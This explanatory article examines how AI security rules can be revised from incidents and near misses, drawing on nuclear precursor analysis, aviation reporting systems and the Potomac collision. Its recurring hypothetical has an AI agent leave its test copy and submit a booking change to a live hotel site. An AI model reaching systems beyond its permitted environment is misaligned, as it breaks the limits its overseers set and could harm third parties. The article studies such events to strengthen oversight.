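# How AI security rules can be revised from incidents and near misses

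## What does it mean for security rules to learn from incidents?

Security rules for AI systems limit what a system can access and do, and determine who must monitor it. People write most of these rules before the system has had much chance to fail. Learning from incidents means changing the rules because something went wrong, or nearly did, and then checking whether the change helped. Airlines and hospitals have worked at this for decades, with mixed results. The practice is still new for AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, judged the learning that should follow a report "not yet mature".

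Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal. The agent's task is to change a hotel booking on a practice copy of a hotel's website, and the written test plan confines it to that copy. But somebody has left the test machine connected to the internet, and the agent submits the change to the hotel's live site instead. The live site rejects the request because it has no booking under that number, and the run ends without affecting any guest. Two days later, an engineer reading the logs notices a web address that should not be there. She has to decide whether to tell anyone, and if she does, someone else has to decide what to change.

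### Seven steps from an event to a better rule

Learning from an event can take seven steps: detect, report, investigate, recommend, revise, adopt, verify. The number is a matter of convenience. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) uses four stages, and *Designing System Reforms*, a study of how organisations turn incident analyses into prevention, describes a five-step cycle by Jacobsson, Ek and Akselsson. Seven is useful because it separates writing a new rule from getting people to follow it. In several of the published models, a failure at any single step affects the end result. If each of seven steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 48% of events (0.9⁷) would end in a changed rule that someone had checked. Real steps are hardly independent, so the figure is only an illustration.

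In the example, detection depended on one engineer reading logs. This isn't very unusual. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If the engineer hadn't looked, the connection would have stayed open with no incident on record, and managers could easily have taken the clean record as proof that there was no open connection. Investigators will also need the logs to learn what the agent did and which permissions it held.

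If she looks but tells nobody, she can disconnect the machine, but a team down the corridor may make the same mistake a month later. Reporting gets the knowledge to people who can act on more than one machine, but it can also give them more reports than they can handle. The hospital managers in *Acting between guidelines and reality*, an interview study of patient safety work, received so many reports that they had to leave the "minor" ones unattended. A report about an agent that damaged nothing would also look minor.

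Investigators then look for the causes behind the immediate trigger. Perhaps whoever set up the machine copied the settings from a project that did need the internet, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking such settings. Without this step, the company would fix one machine or scold one engineer and leave the copied settings in use elsewhere. Rushing an investigation can have much the same effect. *Closing investigations*, on the English health system's policy for serious incidents, concludes that rigid reporting timelines can favour closing an investigation over learning from it.

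A finding about causes still has to be turned into a proposal. One participant in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* described getting "lots and lots of data" about what goes wrong but being much less good at translating it into improvement. Another thought the exercise had become box-ticking. For the hotel case, a usable recommendation might be that every test machine starts without an outside connection, that a named person approves each exception, and that the security team has until the end of the month to arrange this. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* likewise says that a lesson on a building site has to become an action with a time, resources and a person assigned to it.

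Revision puts the recommendation into the written rules, and adoption puts those rules into daily practice, in this company and, if the finding is general enough, in others. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations deploying AI need explicit routines for these steps, to turn observations from the field into updated evaluations and revised policies. Good intentions do not seem to be enough to get recommendations carried out. Pope and Sillito studied 477 incident reports from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, written between 2015 and 2024. The reports contained 1,362 proposed actions, and 30% of those had no link to any tracked piece of work, though engineers may have done some of them anyway. Of the 810 tasks that the researchers could trace, engineers had completed 72.6% and abandoned 10.9%, and the rest were still open.

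That completion rate is higher than the 61.6% for ordinary tasks, partly because more of the ordinary tasks turned out to be duplicates. But post-incident tasks took longer to close, with a median of 68 days against 29 for other tasks, and a quarter of them took 447 days or more. Pope and Sillito found no correlation between a task's priority and the time it stayed open, although the few in the emergency category did close quickly. In earlier research that they review, such delays are put down to a lack of time, clear ownership and urgency. Wikimedia changed software rather than written security rules, and it works in public, so these figures are at best a rough guide to what an AI company would manage.

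The last step is to verify the change. Six months after the rule is revised, someone counts the test machines that still have an outside connection and checks whether any agent has reached a live site since. The two checks can give different results, because agents may get out by another route even if every machine complies. A company that skips this step cannot tell whether the rule works.

There is some evidence that incident reports can lead an organisation to change its policies. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, found that obstetric and neonatal staff, who were used to reporting near misses without fear of punishment, could trace policy changes back to their reporting system. The other division's reports mostly covered bad outcomes, such as falls and medication errors. The comparison covers only two divisions, though, and a policy change doesn't by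 itself show that care became safer.

### One chain of events, several names

A hazard is a standing condition that could lead to an incident. In the hotel case, it was the connected machine, which may have been there for weeks. If a network filter had blocked the agent's request, or the hotel's site had been down that morning, the result would have been a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but didn't because of a safeguard or luck. Instead, the agent reached the site and broke the limit the testers had set. For security work, that makes it an incident if the word means an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a security limit. The rule was meant to enforce the limit, so it failed whether or not a guest lost a room. With a valid booking number, the agent could have caused a much worse incident.

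Others would classify the same event differently. Wei and Heim's sequence goes from hazard to situation (a hazard that something outside is exposed to), then to near miss and harm event. They divide events by whether harm occurred, so the stray request would be a near miss, which they count as a kind of incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets policy guidelines for its mostly wealthy members, reserves "incident" for actual harm. Its *Name it to tame it* classifies potential harm as a "hazard", so the term covers more than standing conditions. Under the OECD definition as given in techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, an event can be a serious hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident.

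The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is discussing another way to divide incidents. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides from May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. The hotel case seems to fit neither of these working definitions, because nobody attacked the agent and the agent harmed nobody. Legal definitions differ too, and are often narrower. Because of such disagreements, a database that includes near misses and one that excludes them will have different counts for the same year, and the gap will mostly reflect their definitions.

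### Standard and protocol

A security protocol is the set of procedures and technical safeguards that one organisation runs. A security standard is a written set of requirements that many organisations must follow or are expected to follow.

The company in the example could change its protocol by Friday, but that would protect only that company. Changing a standard is slower because people from many organisations have to agree on wording that makes sense for test set-ups they have never seen. Detail is lost as the lesson about one hotel site becomes something like "isolate test environments from live systems, and have someone other than the tester confirm it". Protocols and standards can also diverge, since a firm may satisfy a standard on paper while running a sloppy protocol, or may run a protocol that does far more than any standard requires.

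Much of the work on standards for AI incidents is at an early stage. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon were still asking whether the existing guidance on incident response was sufficient. They described plans to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and, separately, to produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

### Who holds which piece

The developer in the hotel case has the model and the logs. If it hired an outside evaluator to run the test, that evaluator may have the only record of the machine's setup. Deployers, the businesses that build the agent into their own products, were not involved in the event but have good reason to hear about it, because their customers' agents will use live hotel sites every day. The hotel, an affected third party, has only one odd rejected request, which its staff probably took for a typing error if they noticed it at all.

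Regulators can compel reports and punish failures. The power to punish tends to make people less candid, which is one reason US aviation sends its voluntary reports to NASA, which has no authority over airlines. Standards bodies such as NIST write requirements and guidance. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, gather accounts from the press or from people who submit them.

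Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. Where people report harm depends on habit as much as on how reporting is designed. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had trouble with a product, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If users of AI products behave likewise, most reports will reach the business nearest the user, which may be unable to change the model. The public databases are open to everyone, but Wei and Heim find that they lack the backing of industry and government and often lack the information needed to learn from incidents.

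*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. The principle is sensible, but the hotel case shows why it is hard to apply, since the party that would have suffered the harm controls nothing and does not know that an AI system was involved.

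### Why not write better rules to begin with?

The testers should have isolated the machine beforehand, and a decent rulebook would have required it. Rules made in advance are worth having for every failure their writers can foresee, and reporting is no substitute for them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that reporting does not prevent hazards beforehand but helps to limit further harm, expose weak controls and inform corrective action (a change meant to stop an event from recurring).

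Failures that nobody foresees are hard to test for before release. Sidhu and colleagues describe pre-release evaluations as testing for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, but users and attackers then create different conditions. Wei and Heim add that language models may show unexpected capabilities after release. They also draw on normal accident theory, according to which complex systems will eventually fail severely whatever their operators do. Even if operators can prevent some of these failures, testing still leaves gaps. Failures can also happen during testing. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems already in use, and monitoring limited to those systems would have missed the hotel case.

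Systems also change after their rules are written. A rule for a chatbot that only produces text covers very little of what an agent with a browser can do. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by technology. If it had been designed before the transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models), it would now put most incidents under "other". Patching, the usual remedy for software flaws, also works less well for AI failures. Wei and Heim contrast security flaws, which a maker can patch, with safety failures, which are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. Much of the protection therefore has to come from rules about the model's surroundings, such as connections, permissions and approvals, and an event like the one at the hotel can inform those rules.

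### By the calendar or by the evidence

An organisation can reopen its rules at fixed intervals, say every two years (scheduled revision), or whenever a sufficiently serious finding arrives (evidence-triggered revision).

When rules are revised on a fixed schedule, everyone knows when to send in proposals, companies can budget for the changes, and the review takes place even when reports have stopped coming in, which may be when it is most needed. But a fixed schedule also delays revisions. If findings arrive at random times, the average wait is half the interval, so under a two-year cycle a finding would wait a year on average before anyone began to redraft the rules. By then the company in the example may have retired the agent.

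Evidence triggers shorten the wait, but they depend on the earlier steps of detection and reporting. They also favour dramatic events, so one frightening event may reopen a rule that a hundred dull near misses should have reopened long before. Sidhu and colleagues worry that continual changes to incident categories would prevent comparison over time. Frequent changes to rules cause much the same problem, because a version replaced after six weeks has not been in force long enough for anyone to tell whether it worked.

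An organisation can revise its rules both on a schedule and in response to incidents, with the schedule as a backstop. The World Internet Conference recommends periodic review for routine situations and reassessment as capabilities evolve and evidence accumulates. In its survey of 24 countries, sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, while six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey relies on public information, and the Conference warns against treating it as a ranking. But if the numbers are roughly right, at least ten of the sixteen countries that can update their standards lack a steady supply of incident reports to guide the updates.

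The value of learning from incidents depends on whether it improves the rules, so that AI systems break fewer limits and cause less harm than they otherwise would, and on whether the many developers, evaluators and governments revising their own rules end up with compatible ones. Either can happen without the other. For example, a company might learn a great deal but share none of it, or an industry might agree on a requirement that has no effect.

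## What can near misses show that accidents cannot?

Serious accidents are usually too rare for a company to judge from them whether its rules work. An unsafe system can go a year without an accident by luck, and improving a rule may not visibly reduce the number of accidents. Near misses happen more often, so counting them can show the effect of a change sooner. But this only helps if the near misses resemble the accidents the company wants to prevent and people report them at a fairly steady rate.

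### Ten thousand runs without an accident

If we count a run of the hotel-booking agent as an accident only when it changes a real guest's booking, then a stray request that changes nothing is a near miss, whether a network filter blocked it or it reached the live site with a booking number that didn't match any booking. Wei and Heim would also class both cases as near misses.

Suppose the company has run the agent 10,000 times without an accident. If the true accident rate were p per run, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call that rate the 95% upper bound, and dividing three by the number of runs approximates it. The record is therefore consistent with an agent that never causes an accident and with one that would alter about 300 bookings in a million runs.

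Suppose the logs contain 50 near misses, and the engineers have good reason to think that 1% of such events end in an accident. The estimated accident rate is 50 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 0.5 in 10,000, which is a sixth of the upper bound. The engineers can also check the 1% against the absence of accidents. If the true share were 10%, the company should have had about five accidents by now. If accidents occur at random, the chance of seeing none would then be e^−5, or about 0.7%, so a share of 10% is hard to believe.

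The near misses contribute less to this estimate than they seem to. With no accident in 50 events, the 95% upper bound on the share that become accidents is about 6%, and 6% of 50 is three accidents in 10,000 runs, the same bound the calculation started with. The sharper estimate comes entirely from the 1% figure, which has to be obtained elsewhere, for example by deliberately sending stray requests to a copy of the filter and counting how many get through. For this reason, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance of a failure from the chance of harm given a failure, with near-miss logs as one source for the chance of a failure. To estimate the chance of harm, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a study of self-driving cars, recommends recording how many hazards led to accidents and how many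 did not. It warns that rarer events give wider confidence intervals. For an agent with no accidents on record, this method gives the same 6% upper bound.

Near misses are more useful for detecting change, because nobody needs to know the share as long as it stays the same. Suppose the company tightens its rule on test machines and then finds 25 near misses in the next 10,000 runs, down from 50 in the previous 10,000. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Expected accidents would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and in 47% of such comparisons (e^−0.75) neither period would contain an accident. The company would need a million runs in each period to expect 50 accidents before the change and 25 after it.

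All of this assumes that the runs are independent. If one badly configured machine produced all 50 near misses in a week, the company has learned about only one fault, and unplugging that machine would lower the count without improving any rule. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes calculating the margin of error by resampling whole clusters of runs that shared a task or a group of agents. It also recommends recording every attempt, including the blocked ones. None of the material on AI agents that it examined was detailed enough to estimate such rates, so for now the figure of 50 in 10,000 is mostly hypothetical.

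### Do small failures and serious ones share causes?

The arithmetic depends on the assumption that near misses and accidents come from the same process. In workplace safety, this idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who published a ratio of accidents to injuries in 1931. He drew on work with around 1,500 organisations, according to Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports the ratio as follows: of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People draw this as a triangle, and many safety managers concluded that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base would also reduce the major injuries at the tip.

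Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers. An article from ASSP, an American association of safety professionals, reports that his original data are no longer available and that his definitions of serious and minor injuries are unclear. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that national statistics do show some kind of pyramid. But a pyramid appears wherever serious outcomes are rarer than mild ones, whether or not they have the same causes.

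Michael Taubitz ran into the problem in the late 1980s as global safety director at General Motors. He told Safety+Health that the exposures that killed workers there had nothing to do with sprains and strains. If he was right, cutting sprains would not have prevented deaths. Senior managers were hard to persuade because they believed that driving minor injuries towards zero would eliminate deaths too.

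The safety blogger heach (2011) defends Heinrich, arguing that his claim about common causes applied only to similar accidents, and that critics who compare accidents by their consequences alone have missed this. An example in *Beyond the Safety Triangle* shows what "similar" means. An object falls from a crane and may kill the person below, graze them or miss, and the cause is the same each time. The same document quotes Heinrich as admitting, fifty years after the triangle, that severe injuries have different causes from minor ones, but he died in 1962, so the admission presumably came from the people who later updated his book. According to the ASSP article, Heinrich held in the 1931 and 1950 editions that the causes were generally the same.

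The defence seems right as far as it goes, and it limits which near misses are worth counting together. A stray booking request that the filter blocked and one that got through both start from the same connected machine, much like the object from the crane. Misspelt guest names are more like the sprains and strains. A company that counted misspellings and stray requests together as "minor agent errors" could lower the total a lot by fixing the spelling, even if stray requests were as frequent as before.

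### Weighing events instead of counting them

Similar near misses can differ greatly in how close they came to an accident. Suppose the filter blocked 40 of the 50 stray requests, and lets through one request in 1,000. The other ten reached the live site, where an invented booking number matches a real booking one time in 20. The expected number of accidents is 40 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54, close to the earlier figure, and the ten unblocked requests account for 93% of it. If the next period brings 15 blocked requests and ten unblocked ones, the number of near misses halves, but the expected number of accidents falls by less than 5%.

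The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long weighed events in roughly this way. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a review committee that urged more use of operating data in 1978, and to the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, which recommended that the whole industry evaluate its experience systematically. Plants must report certain events, and a national laboratory screens out about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts enter what failed into a probabilistic model of the particular plant and calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was.

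The calculation depends on the type of event. After a reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the probability that the event would lead to core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing had set off an emergency, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted. According to the programme's web page, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an equipment fault is a "precursor" if that increase is one in a million or higher. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher.

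According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), the programme received 165 reports in 2024 and examined 24 of them as possible precursors. Nine qualified, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a fault that no plant had reported.

Two events from that year show how much a plain count depends on the threshold. At the Waterford plant, a transformer caught fire, the reactor shut down, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire. At FitzPatrick, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in a backup generator, with an exposure time of 195 days. The analysts put the fire at six in a million and the leak between one and ten in a million. Only the leak entered the count, because events that shut down a reactor must meet a plant-specific threshold, which was 18 in a million at Waterford.

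The weights greatly affect the overall picture. Hunter lists 74 precursors for 2015–2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, carry about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carries as much risk as 67 of the others. Removing them would lower the decade's count by less than 3% but its total risk by about two thirds.

Weighting does not remove the problem of small numbers. Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for trends and found one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors with a p-value of 0.05, which could easily be chance with nine tests at that level. Hunter also takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that the plants' risk management is effective. That reading is generous, because at about seven precursors a year, a test would probably miss a rise or fall of a quarter between the first half of the decade and the second. Failures of backup generators produced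 16 precursors in three years, tying the programme's record, and even this increase was not statistically significant.

To copy the method, an AI company would have to estimate the odds at each step between a fault and a disaster. Nuclear engineers use a model of each plant for this. The company would need something similar for its filters, permissions and approvals, and would have to revise the estimates whenever a new AI model might behave differently. Even crude weights, such as ones based on how many safeguards were still in place when the event stopped, would probably be better than a raw count of near misses.

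### Reading a lucky escape as a success

A near miss can also make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's mission had succeeded, failed, or avoided failure partly by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and only failure made a significant difference.

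Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one exercise, participants entered operating decisions day by day and could look up estimates of wheel damage. In one of the experiments, according to the paper's supplement, both groups received the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more readily. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

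Some comfort after near misses is justified. In the worked example, 50 events without an accident were evidence that such events seldom end in one, and an engineer who had feared that 10% of them do should have relaxed somewhat. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of rational updating explained their results, and concluded that people's sense of danger had fallen without a matching change in their estimates of the odds. Coin tosses make the distinction easier to see, since earlier luck contains no information about the next toss. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants predicted tosses and then chose a bet on their next five predictions. The bets ranged from a guaranteed 25 cents to $8 for getting all five right. Participants who had been lucky at first made riskier bets, although one of the five experiments,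 which used a cruder measure of risk-taking, did not detect the effect.

AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* slightly overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed supply and demand for insurance when people had to guess what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued the insurance. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) sets out to explain when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action. The reaction seems to depend largely on whether people see the near miss as a disaster that did not occur or one that almost did.

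Companies with safety departments might do better than people in a laboratory. To find out, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007, an industry whose risk had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Their near misses were events that "could have been worse but for the intervention of good fortune", as reported in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression (a model for counts of events) to compare each airline with its own record over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not produce the result.

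The airlines improved after accidents, their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. The study is observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, but the pattern is close to what the experiments would predict. It also suggests that organizations are unlikely to learn from near misses like the hotel case, because a blocked web request gives little sign of danger.

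Tinsley later wrote that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses from which organisations could have learned. Close calls also preceded the 2025 mid-air collision over the Potomac. Such cases are a good reason to look at near misses, but they cannot show how often a near miss leads to a disaster, because they leave out the many near misses that did not lead to one.

### When people report more, or less

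Everything so far has treated the number of near misses as known. For events that people have to notice and report, a company only has the number of reports, which is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Either can change without the other:

| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rule | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| After it, with staff more willing to report | 25 | 80% | 20 |
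| After it, with staff afraid of blame | 50 | 20% | 10 |

The count stays the same in the middle row even though the rule worked. In the last row, the rule had no effect, but the count fell by 50% because the manager frightened people out of reporting, and the manager can present that drop as an improvement.

The share of near misses that people report changes in practice. Madsen also examined two decades of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), near misses were less likely to be recorded when the agency's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when NASA put more emphasis on safety relative to other goals. The number of reports can therefore be lowest when the organisation is most careless. Conversely, if a new reporting scheme succeeds, the number of reports should rise, and outsiders may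 mistake this for a decline in safety.

If a company knows roughly what share of events staff report, it can at least estimate a range for the total. For example, if staff report between 40% and 80% of events, 20 reports mean there were between 25 and 50 events. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends such ranges for incident databases, which mostly capture highly visible events, and the range widens as the unreported share grows. It suggests that it would be better for researchers to get audit data directly from the organisations that run the systems.

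A count is much easier to trust when most events are reported. Wei and Heim cite a rare example in the full version of their paper, an estimate that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Reporting every strike would raise that count by only about a tenth, so if reports doubled, most of the increase would have to come from more strikes.

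An AI company could estimate the share of its near misses that staff report by searching the logs independently of those reports. If the search finds 30 stray requests and staff had reported 12 of them, the share is about 40%. Repeating the search after a rule change would show whether the share had changed. The estimate will be too high if people also tend to report the events that are easy to find in the logs, and it will leave out events that the logs don't record.

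## How does aviation turn a report into a changed rule?

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, launched a system for sharing such warnings in 1975.

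Collecting reports proved easier than using them to change rules. The people who run the reporting system cannot change a rule, so aviation also relies on accident investigators, binding orders from regulators and agreements across the industry.

### One report's path through NASA

A pilot who mishears a clearance and descends 500 feet too low, with no harm done, can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. NASA, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish her. The FAA asked for this arrangement because it "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the programme, according to a statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

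NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff, mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, would handle her report. Two analysts screen it within five working days. They group it with any other reports of the same event, and one of them may call her with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify her, returns the strip of the form with her name on it, and destroys the original. After that, nobody can get her name from NASA or go back to her with new questions.

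The returned strip is also her proof that she reported. The FAA may still learn of the low descent from a controller or a radar recording. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it can then find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly;
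- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she sent the report within ten days of the event, or of when she should have noticed it.

This immunity is limited, because the finding still counts as a violation and the waiver would not cover a second slip within five years. The FAA also promises not to use the report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against her. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities with the names left in, so the system is mainly for near misses and hazards.

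ASRS began with about 400 reports a month. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, although it lists 8,846 for February 2026. ASRS staff have issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. An alert is a de-identified warning to whoever can fix the problem. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, an airport representative replied that the area met the standards but that the airport would enlarge and move the painted "X" anyway. After another, an FAA office found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and promised a correction. NASA chose these examples, and it acknowledges in its briefing that ASRS has no authority to correct anything itself.

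Some of the reports also go into a searchable public database. The staff do not have time to analyze every report fully. In an older article by InvestigateWest, the system's director said that funding had been flat since 1997, and only 20% of reports were then going through the full process. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that nobody verifies the reports. The database is therefore useful for learning how something goes wrong, but it gives a poor estimate of how often that happens.

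The reports have contributed to rules as well as repairs. NASA says they played a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. It also acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented cannot be known.

### Investigators who can only recommend

If the low descent had ended in a crash, the case would have gone to accident investigators. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty underlying international civil aviation, makes the country where the accident happened responsible for the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the operator's home country, may take part. The only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the investigators do not apportion blame or liability. They should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report should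 follow within twelve months of the accident where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*).

Aviation often has no final report on which to base a rule change. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 airliner accidents worldwide from 2020 to 2024, about 59 of them fatal. According to Airways, the Foundation found final reports for only about 58% of airline accidents in those years and about 41% of the fatal ones. Even the most recent of these accidents was more than a year old when the Foundation published its findings. If the 58% figure applies to the same 551 accidents, about 230 did not yet have a final report that other countries could learn from.

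In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the FAA and cannot give it orders, so it issues numbered recommendations. In its February 2026 letters about the Potomac collision, NTSB (2026) asked each recipient to reply within 90 days with what it had done or intended to do. The board publicly grades the replies, with labels such as "Open—Acceptable Response", and keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or stops pursuing it.

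The agency that receives a safety recommendation can still refuse it. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require air-tour operators in busy areas to carry equipment that picks up other aircraft's position broadcasts and warns the pilot. In November 2024, the FAA answered that its current requirements were adequate. The Potomac collision happened two months later. The rule the NTSB wanted would not have covered the airliner, but the board's simulation suggests that similar equipment would have alerted its crew 59 seconds before impact. The warning they received came about 20 seconds before impact. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that an FAA official later testified that the agency supported a much wider requirement.

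### Orders that operators must obey

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft or part and expects it in others of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive requires an inspection, repair or limitation and sets a deadline, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft that does not comply. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment first, but an emergency directive takes effect at once. Other countries usually follow the directives of the country where the aircraft was designed, so one finding can change the requirements for a worldwide fleet within days.

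Directives apply only to products. Moving a badly placed flight path or relieving overworked tower controllers requires a different kind of order, and in those cases the regulator may have to correct its own work.

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, provides for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other listed staff must report listed types of event within 72 hours, and their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority. Anyone may report other events voluntarily. An employer that identifies a risk must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. An organisation that receives an ASRS alert faces no such deadlines. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. However, staff who are legally required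 to report might write only what the law demands, and the voluntary system exists partly to collect the information they leave out.

### Agreeing on changes across an industry

US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in the late 1990s. A White House commission had just called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The members decided to use past accidents to find the changes that would prevent the most deaths, and to carry them out largely by agreement.

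A joint analysis team took a type of accident, such as flying a sound aircraft into the ground, and went through past crashes event by event, noting what had gone wrong at each point and proposing interventions. The team then scored each intervention on how well it would have worked if everyone had used it as intended, how likely people were to use it that way, and how much the problem would matter for future flights. An alarm that warns of rising terrain would score well on all three, while a memo reminding pilots to watch for mountains would presumably score poorly, mainly because pilots would be less likely to follow it.

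A second team assessed the candidates on cost, technology, regulation and time, and turned the best into "safety enhancements", each with a responsible organisation. CAST adopted these by consensus. Manufacturers then changed equipment, airlines changed training and procedures, and the FAA issued guidance or rules. Each member paid for its own part. Because adoption required consensus, any member could hold up a proposal, but the companies carrying out a change had already agreed to it.

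Finally, a third team tracked which enhancements the members had completed and estimated how much of the risk in the historical accidents those enhancements would have removed. Since 2007, the members have also had a shared programme called ASIAS, which pools flight data and voluntary reports from airlines and government so they can look for hazards before a crash.

The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The usual calculation adds up the share of people on board who died in each crash, then divides the total by the number of flights. US airlines had no passenger deaths in 1998, so the comparison must rest on an average over earlier years. Those years probably include 1996, when the crashes of ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 killed 340 people. People tend to set safety targets after bad years, and some improvement would then have followed anyway.

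Much else changed in the same decade, and the FAA itself credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities alongside CAST. Their effects are hard to separate. For example, CAST made terrain alarms a safety enhancement and the FAA required them by rule in 2000, but some airlines had begun installing them before either step. The period also ends just before February 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people.

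The years after Colgan are better evidence that safety had improved. US airlines went almost sixteen years without another major fatal crash. In the 1990s they had averaged about one a year or more, and at that rate a gap that long would almost never happen by chance. We can't tell from this how much of the improvement was due to CAST.

### 15,214 close approaches over the Potomac

The run ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river that crossed under the approach to one of the runways. According to Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing plane, even if it kept to the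 eastern shoreline. The Army helicopter was flying above that maximum, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The investigators found that several data systems had been recording close approaches for years:

| What the systems recorded near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane and helicopter within about one nautical mile and 400 feet of height | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
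| Of these, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet of height | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 |
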